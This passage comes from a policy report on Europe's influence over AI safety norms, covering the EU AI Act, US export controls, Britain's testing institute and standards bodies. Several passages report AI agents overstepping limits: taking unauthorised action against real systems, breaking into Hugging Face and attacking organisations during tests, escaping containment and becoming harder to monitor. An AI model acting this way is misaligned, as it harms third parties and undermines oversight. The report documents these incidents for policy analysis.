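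President Trump has also issued executive orders that try to restrict state AI laws, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). State legislatures have continued regardless, with more than 1,800 AI bills across 46 states by July 2026.

A second practice, writing down how a model should behave, seems to have passed from American companies into European rules. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its models in May 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to describe how they intend a model to operate, and its drafters noted that people often call such a document a "model specification".

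### European companies at each stage

The table shows how many companies took part at each stage, by headquarters location. Google and its London laboratory DeepMind count as one American company. The company names come from the announcements above, the forum's membership list and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Date | All companies | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing agreement | November 2023 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
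| Seoul commitments, first signatories | May 2024 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Seoul commitments, with later signatories | February 2025 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| Published frameworks | December 2025 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Frontier Model Forum | September 2026 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Mistral is the European company in every case. The UK government last updated the official list of Seoul signatories in February 2025. By June 2026, Mistral had not published the framework it promised two years earlier. The European numbers have therefore not improved since 2023, while American companies have gained a new forum for agreeing on norms.

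If DeepMind were counted by where its staff work, nearly every row would gain a European name. Its Frontier Safety Framework was one of the earliest such frameworks. Its London researchers have probably influenced AI safety more than anyone at Mistral has, but Google's executives decide what the company signs.

Mistral has also passed up chances to take part. It has not answered the G7's questionnaire on how AI developers manage risk, although France is a G7 country and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all answered. When the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the safety practices of nine AI companies, Mistral came last with 0.33 points, where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

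Mistral scored low partly because it disclosed little. It did not answer the institute's survey, and ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. The institute favours strong precautions against extreme risks and criticises Mistral's leaders for downplaying them. Other observers might score the company less harshly, but they would also find the framework missing.

Mistral could reply that safety frameworks are meant for frontier models and that its own models are some way behind. Schwab and colleagues estimate that none of them reaches the 10^26 training operations at which SB 53 applies. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, where weaker models may offer little help, but less so for cyberattacks. Mistral's Large 4 beat every other model on one hacking test, partly because its American rivals refused some of the tasks.

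More European developers probably would not make safety norms stricter or bring them closer to what European governments want. A company that competes with OpenAI on a much smaller budget has a strong incentive to resist costly tests. Europeans would gain influence over the norms, but that influence would belong to the companies' owners.

### How much the companies' promises bind them

The frameworks leave the companies that wrote them plenty of freedom. *Common Elements* describes what the frameworks share, while *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores their quality. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice from all twelve frameworks would score 54%. Many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check whether it has complied.

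According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic, whose safety policy was the first of its kind, made its change in the policy's third version, in February 2026.

Vague promises in companies' safety frameworks strengthen the case that developers have the most influence, because they leave the decision about when to stop to whoever is in charge at the time. If a framework specified exactly when to stop, anyone could hold the company to it, and it would matter less who owned the model.

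On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence" at the White House. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and report to an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

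The accord contains no penalties, and the signatories did not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-regulation". But the text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law, as the frameworks did. If Congress writes them into law, it will probably start from practices that six American companies agreed on among themselves.

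### What the American government gained

Companies write these norms only as far as their own government lets them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days, with a focus on hacking abilities. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, without a licensing law, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

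Officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The export control order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It was the first known American use of export controls against a particular AI model.

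European users lost both models overnight and did not get them back until 1 July. In practice they were no worse off than Americans, because Anthropic could not sort customers by nationality and switched the models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most businesses could keep working with a slightly weaker model. Researchers who had built the new models into their work had more trouble. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Philippe Baptiste, the French research minister, warned that such a "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other sciences.

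The European Commission could do little about it, because EU law can stop a company from selling an unsafe model in Europe but cannot make the United States allow a sale. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was examining the consequences, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

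The terms on which the models returned matter more for safety norms than the interruption. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in its models, to report malicious activity to federal officials immediately, and to coordinate with the US government on safety protocols, standards and release procedures for all current and future models. Europeans will therefore use Anthropic's next models under safety procedures it has agreed with the US government.

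OpenAI took note of the order against Anthropic. Two weeks later, at the government's request, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it could not launch the model broadly until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is now "voluntary" in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a steady critic of Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes similar complaints. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, who said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

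Government control can grow without weakening companies. A writer for the law journal Just Security argues that the June order will give both industry and the White House more power, since companies join voluntary rules when it suits them. The September accord fits this argument, because Anthropic signed it after the confrontation with the company.

The administration finished the details of the testing scheme in August but has not published them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the scheme covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters more for Europe, because Britain hopes to gain influence through such sharing.

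### Testing models instead of building them

A country without a frontier developer can try to become the place where developers have their models tested. If its testers are good enough, companies will want their findings, and the testers' methods may become standard. Britain has tried hardest to do this. Its AI Security Institute, set up by the government in 2023, is the best-funded public body that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

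Testers can find out things that a regulator would otherwise have to take on trust. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times in ten test runs, as Schwab and colleagues note. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar incidents that month. The institute, a public body, thus had its own evidence on an issue that both companies had strong commercial reasons to play down.

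But the institute tests new models under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on the companies and, since 2026, on the US government. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

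The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a sensible reason for a delay, since a model that is good at hacking endangers everyone who has not yet fixed their software. The British institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

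Donald Trump told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a UK agency at an awkward time for Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Burnham wanted a single set of global principles, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

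The administration withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph article cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

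Britain got its access back in less than three weeks, which few other countries could have managed. The institute's skills presumably helped, since companies and American officials both benefit from its findings. This gives Britain real influence, but only while those companies and officials remain interested. The institute also cannot block a release if it finds something alarming.

### What the EU and the network of institutes can do

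The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the legal power that Britain's institute lacks. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can fine a developer that refuses. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public testing bodies they studied have the power to act on what they find.

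This power covers models on the EU market. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, has not put it on that market, so the AI Office probably could not have demanded it either. Britain's voluntary agreements can cover a model earlier than EU law can, but EU law is harder to refuse once the model is on sale.

Public institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where they can compare methods and run tests together. This helps smaller countries that cannot afford a full testing team. The network cannot make a company hand over a model. It is also not a promising place to complain about American restrictions, because the United States is a member.

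Testers don't need a company's permission to study open-weight models, the best of which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. An institute in Paris or Berlin could study hacking or deception in a recent Chinese model. But it would learn about dangers a few months late, and it could not check how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards work.

### Proposals for a pooled European laboratory

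Some European politicians and researchers want governments to pool their money in one large laboratory, which they often call a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European states fund together. Von der Leyen made the comparison in February 2025 when she announced the gigafactories. The comparison is loose, because the gigafactories will share computing power among many companies and researchers, while CERN's member states jointly plan and pay for very large machines that serve a common research programme.

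A pooled laboratory that trained its own frontier model would give European governments the knowledge and control that OpenAI and Google have now. Governments could decide what to test for, when to release the model and whom to tell about its dangers. The main obstacle is cost. The €30 billion that the EU plans for all its gigafactories would cover less than a year of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The laboratory would need similar sums every year, mostly for experiments. Governments would also have to agree on a site, a director and priorities, which could take years.

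A laboratory that only tested models would cost far less. It could combine Britain's experienced testers with the EU's right to demand access, and work on open-weight models when companies refused to cooperate. Some American companies might share less with it than they do with the British institute, because it would work with a regulator that could fine them. The laboratory also wouldn't help European customers if the US government cut off their access to a model again.

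The testing laboratory looks like a better use of a limited budget than a European model for influencing safety norms. Other developers would not copy the safety rules of a mediocre European model, but they can adopt a good test no matter who wrote it. A supporter of building the model could reply that testers who have never trained a frontier model will always lag behind people who have.

### Countries with less influence than Europe

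Most of the world has less say than Europe does. None of the 20 Seoul signatories is from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, nor are any of the ten countries whose agencies were to test models under the Bletchley agreement. Treaty-making has been similarly uneven. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, let eleven non-member states help negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for it as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

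Absence from norm-setting affects which risks the norms cover. Frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. As Okolo and Raji describe, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy also lists electronic waste, carbon emissions, the threat data centres pose to water supplies, and the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity in Africa.

Kenya and Nigeria are nevertheless drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. A company that disliked those duties could easily leave either market, but leaving the EU, with its 450 million people, would be much harder.

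## The view that the European Union sets norms through its market

Any company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people has to follow EU law, wherever its headquarters are. On this view, Europe can influence safety norms without a frontier developer of its own, because foreign developers will build their models to European rules and sell the same models everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) first described this process and gave it its name. EU governments hoped the AI Act would work this way. When they approved it in 2024, they said it "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

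The effect has two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules in other markets even though no law there requires it. In the *de jure* form, foreign governments pass laws like the EU's, sometimes because their own exporters already comply and want local rivals to do the same.

### The five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions for the effect, all of which must hold. The consumer market must be so large that companies cannot afford to leave it, and regulators must have enough skill and authority to enforce the rules. Politicians must want strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard has usually met the others too. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take to a country with looser rules. Finally, companies must prefer selling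 one product worldwide to making a separate version for Europe.

Bradford considers the last condition the most informative because it explains why companies follow EU rules worldwide in some fields and only within Europe in others. Sometimes the law prevents companies from treating markets differently. Two global companies, for example, cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, or the savings from making one product are too large to give up. A company may also fear for its reputation if customers elsewhere learn that Europeans get better protection.

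### The 2022 forecast for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both forms of the effect for parts of the law. Their conditions were close to Bradford's, but instead of asking whether consumers could move, they asked whether customers would keep buying a product if compliance made it more expensive or worse.

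They were most confident about some "high-risk" uses, a category the Commission thought would make up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices, legal software and some worker-management systems abroad, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. A company that needs two versions may have to split them early in development, which they called "early forking", and maintain both.

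Nobody can test that part of the forecast yet, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought that legislators might add some and that the effect might extend to those models. Legislators did add them, and the duties have applied since August 2025, so this part of the forecast can already be tested.

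### How the Code of Practice came about

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in the most advanced category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The additional European rules may therefore cover Mistral's largest models even though California's law on frontier models does not.

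The Act sets out these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice gives the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, safety specialists, copyright holders and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts chaired the working groups and included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who has warned about its dangers. They went through three drafts and published the final text on 10 July 2025, after missing a May target, the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

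The thousand participants in drafting the Code did not have equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory complained during the drafting that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less direct access. The experts needed to know what developers could do, but the companies that would have to follow the Code were also among those best placed to shape it.

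The safety chapter adopts the frontier safety framework, which American companies invented, and has each signatory write one and submit it to a regulator, the AI Office. Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), decide whether they are acceptable using criteria it set in advance, and report the result. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. After a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. Companies still write the criteria, so they keep much of the discretion they had under the voluntary frameworks, but the AI Office can ask to see their reasoning and can fine a company that breaks the underlying law.

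### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The table sorts them by headquarters, leaving out AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo, which are too obscure to place with confidence.

| Headquarters | Signed the whole Code | Signed the safety chapter only | Prominent developers that did not sign |
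|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | xAI | Meta |
| Europe | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Mistral, Pleias | | |
| China | | | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Elsewhere | Bria AI, Cohere | | |

Four of the five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks have therefore accepted the safety chapter. Signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

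Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach. Only Meta's refusal is evidence against the EU's influence on safety, because Meta objected to the Code as a whole.

No Chinese company has signed. This matters more than Meta's absence because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market has the same duties as OpenAI. But Europeans who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the AI Office decides, and a fine is little threat to a developer without offices or much revenue in Europe.

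Most of the European signatories are too small for the safety chapter to apply to them. Their signatures mainly concern documentation and copyright.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, have models taken off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

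The maximum fine is far above the $1 million per violation in California's law, but it is still modest for a frontier developer, which would be hurt much more by an order to withdraw a model. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion would be $135 million, slightly more than the company spent each day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

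By then the summer's incidents had become more urgent for the regulator. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming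 harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, citing people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office has not fined a developer or ordered a change to a model.

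The case will depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the companies won the argument over testing, the Act would not cover the stage at which some of the most alarming incidents have happened.

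### The 2026 amendments

Critics at home and abroad wanted the EU to loosen the Act, and in July 2026 it partly did. The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a larger "digital omnibus". Legislators separated the AI changes from the rest and hurried them through before the first high-risk duties were due to start in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation at that point.

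The best-known provision of the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk duties by 16 months for standalone systems and one year for AI in products, because neither the national authorities nor the technical standards were ready. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler paperwork, and some concessions now extend to slightly larger ones. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

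The amendments move machinery, including robots, out of the main high-risk system and into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. European manufacturers will then follow one law instead of two overlapping ones.

Other provisions make the Act stricter. The ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent also covers child sexual abuse material, and it applies to both general and purpose-built tools. A provider violates it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A company could most easily comply by changing the model or its filters, so the ban may be one of the better tests of whether a European rule changes a product worldwide.

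The AI Office also gained exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, its officials can now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue. The Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. It now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and the Code remains voluntary.

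The articles that set out the duties of general-purpose model developers did not change. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, took the original proposal as a sign that Europe was moving towards America's more permissive approach. That is a fair description of the high-risk rules, but not of the rules for frontier models, where the EU kept the duties and strengthened its enforcement.

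### The market, the regulator and the strictness of the rules

Bradford's condition about market size has held up well. Europe has more users of language models than the United States, and the leading American developers sell there. None of them has left because of the AI Act. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from customers outside the United States, but it did so because of American security concerns, not European rules.

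The EU's regulatory capacity is weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung expected when they counted its skill at writing and enforcing rules among its strengths. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports it, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

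A small team can still do a lot when it has only a few companies to watch. The bigger problem is that it depends on what those companies choose to tell it. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It called for ways to verify these declarations, for instance by checking how much compute a company has used. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources but set no figure.

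The EU's rules for frontier models are still the strictest on paper, since no other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues studied requires developers to evaluate their models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about the laws, but the American government has used export controls to take two models away from customers worldwide and has delayed the general release of another. The AI Office has done nothing comparable. If the strictest regulator sets the norm, as the theory predicts, the United States arguably sets it in cybersecurity, with hardly any legislation.

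As Bradford says, consumers cannot move away from the EU's rules, but AI development can, and most of it was never in Europe. The EU's rules can always reach a European user of ChatGPT, while the researchers who decide how to contain an experimental agent mostly work in California, which is why the dispute about testing matters so much.

Bradford's list also leaves out the reaction of other governments. In 2021 Bradford described the effect as a quiet form of power that needs neither coercion nor agreement, but the US government now openly opposes European digital rules. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further changes to those rules, according to CEPA. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump warned that Europe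 would pay "a very big price" after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets. A company that expects its government to retaliate has less reason to adapt to European rules in advance. Anton Leicht, a critic of the AI Act whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that rules of this kind worked abroad only while few politicians paid attention to them.

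### Whether companies make a separate version for Europe

Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is easier to split by market than data protection was. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which keeping a weaker system for everyone else made no sense. With AI, the trained model can be identical everywhere, and only its documentation changes. A developer can give European customers a full risk assessment and others a short summary at little extra cost.

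Iradukunda (2025) argues the opposite for frontier models. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so the Code becomes the global baseline for anyone who signs. Christoph accepts that frontier models could be an exception if the EU specifies early enough what has to change.

Both arguments can be right about different duties. Copyright policies, summaries of training data and notices to users are easy to confine to Europe. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to confine, since a company that has tested a model for its European release has the results for every other market. Containment is the hardest to confine, because no company could build a test environment that keeps an agent off the internet but protects only European servers. So the EU's influence would be greatest over testing, if its courts agree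 that the Act applies to it.

Companies can also release nothing in Europe for a while, which costs less than making two versions. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in the EU until the following spring, blaming the bloc's competition rules. Meta withheld Llama models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and later excluded users based in the EU from the licence. These delays show that companies can sometimes do without the European market, at least for a single feature. However, the disputes mostly concerned competition and privacy law, and the companies already earned plenty in Europe from other products. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would hold back its main model because of the AI Act's safety duties.

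The best example of change in the other direction also comes from privacy law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. In late April, days before the service returned there, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have planned this anyway, but the timing suggests the Italian order at least sped it up.

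There is little evidence that the AI Act itself sets norms outside the EU. Developers now mention the Act in their policies, and Anthropic has a compliance document that covers both the Californian and the European rules on reporting incidents. But when two laws have similar requirements, it is hard to tell which one caused a change, and many of the practices were in company frameworks before either law took effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that a mention in a company policy is influence without impact. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing how it tests or releases a model after a European demand and keeping the change in the United States. The proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could produce the first such case.

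### Laws in other countries

The *de jure* effect is easier to measure, because laws are public. Bradford (2025) noted that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on AI laws, and argued that America's retreat from regulation gave Europe a chance to lead. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that by July 2026 sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

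Other governments have thus taken up the topics the EU regulates much more than the obligations it imposes. Some may also have come to these topics through the international summits, in which case the AI Act was only part of the reason.

The EU is meanwhile trying to persuade other governments directly. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk, it has renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, encouraged by the Democrats' victory in November's US congressional elections. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will turn to cooperation where market pressure alone does not spread its rules abroad.

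### The lobbying of late 2023

If Europe's influence comes from its market, having few developers might help, since fewer European companies would press for weak rules. The best evidence on this comes from the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and that the law govern the uses of AI rather than the models.

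France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral was seven months old and had Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg was then Germany's best-known model developer. Both companies lobbied for lighter duties, arguing that the rules would burden small European companies more than OpenAI or Google. That argument was reasonable for paperwork but less convincing for the safety duties, which legislators meant for only the most powerful models.

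The three governments lost most of the argument. The deal of December 2023 imposed binding duties on developers of all general-purpose models and additional duties on developers of the most powerful ones, all enforceable by fines. Codes remained only as a way to comply with the law. Developers of open-source models were exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their models were among the most powerful, which suited Mistral. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment, which annoyed politicians who had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative.

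Mistral held the same view after the law passed. In July 2025, a week before the Code came out, it joined Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A year later they got much of what they had asked for on high-risk systems but nothing on general-purpose models.

Bradford's work suggests how home companies might instead lead to stricter rules. Northern European countries with strict environmental laws have wanted the whole EU to adopt them, so that their own companies would not be at a disadvantage. European AI developers would have the same motive if they already met higher safety standards than their rivals. At present the reverse is true. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's grades, and Anthropic came first.

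If Europe had had several large AI developers, it would probably have written a weaker AI Act. In 2023 two young companies were enough to win over the French and German governments. The Parliament held out against them, but it would have had a much harder time against a European company the size of OpenAI. The Act might have been easier to enforce, though, because fining a company in Paris does not provoke an American tariff, and because regulators could have hired people who had trained frontier models.

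## Who writes the technical standards for AI and robots

Even when the EU passes a strict law, engineers on standards committees often decide what it requires of a particular product. The EU's machinery law leaves them as much to decide as the AI Act does. Europe should find it easier to be well represented on these committees than among frontier developers, because joining a committee takes a few experts with time to spare, while training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips.

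### How a standard is made

An international standard begins as a proposal to one of ISO's technical committees. The national standards bodies on the committee, such as BSI in Britain, consult experts at home and decide whether to take on the project. If they do, a working group of experts writes a working draft. The committee's members then comment on the text as a committee draft until they agree. According to ISO (2026), it next becomes a draft international standard, which needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote. The final draft must pass a second vote with the same threshold before ISO publishes it.

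Experts and national bodies hold different kinds of power. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, which are mostly companies. In the ballot, each country has one vote, so Ireland counts for as much as the United States or China. If 40 countries vote, eleven "no" votes are enough to stop a standard. The EU's 27 member states could block almost any standard if they all took part and voted together.

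Voting "no" gives a country little control over individual clauses, though. The experts have settled the scope, definitions and structure before the ballot, and a country that dislikes one clause has to decide whether blocking it is worth losing the whole standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can offer it as the first draft, and later participants then argue over its wording.

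*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, argues that early information is central to influence over international standards. A company that hears of a project late has to accept a standard that suits its rivals' products or pay to change its own. Büthe and Mattli argue that European companies usually hear earlier. Most European countries have a single national standards body that collects views and speaks for everyone, which fits the way ISO works, whereas the United States has many competing standards organisations. If they are right, European companies should be stronger on ISO committees than they are in the AI and robotics market.

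### From the international AI committee to the European one

ISO runs its AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical engineering. Little about SC 42's membership is public. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Of seven international standards that were relevant to the EU's work and had a named editor, six also had an editor from a company, two of them from Microsoft and one from IBM.

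SC 42's standards can end up in European law because European bodies often adopt international standards. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from ISO or the IEC. The remit of JTC 21, their joint AI committee, includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. A company whose proposals SC 42 had accepted therefore started with an advantage in Europe.

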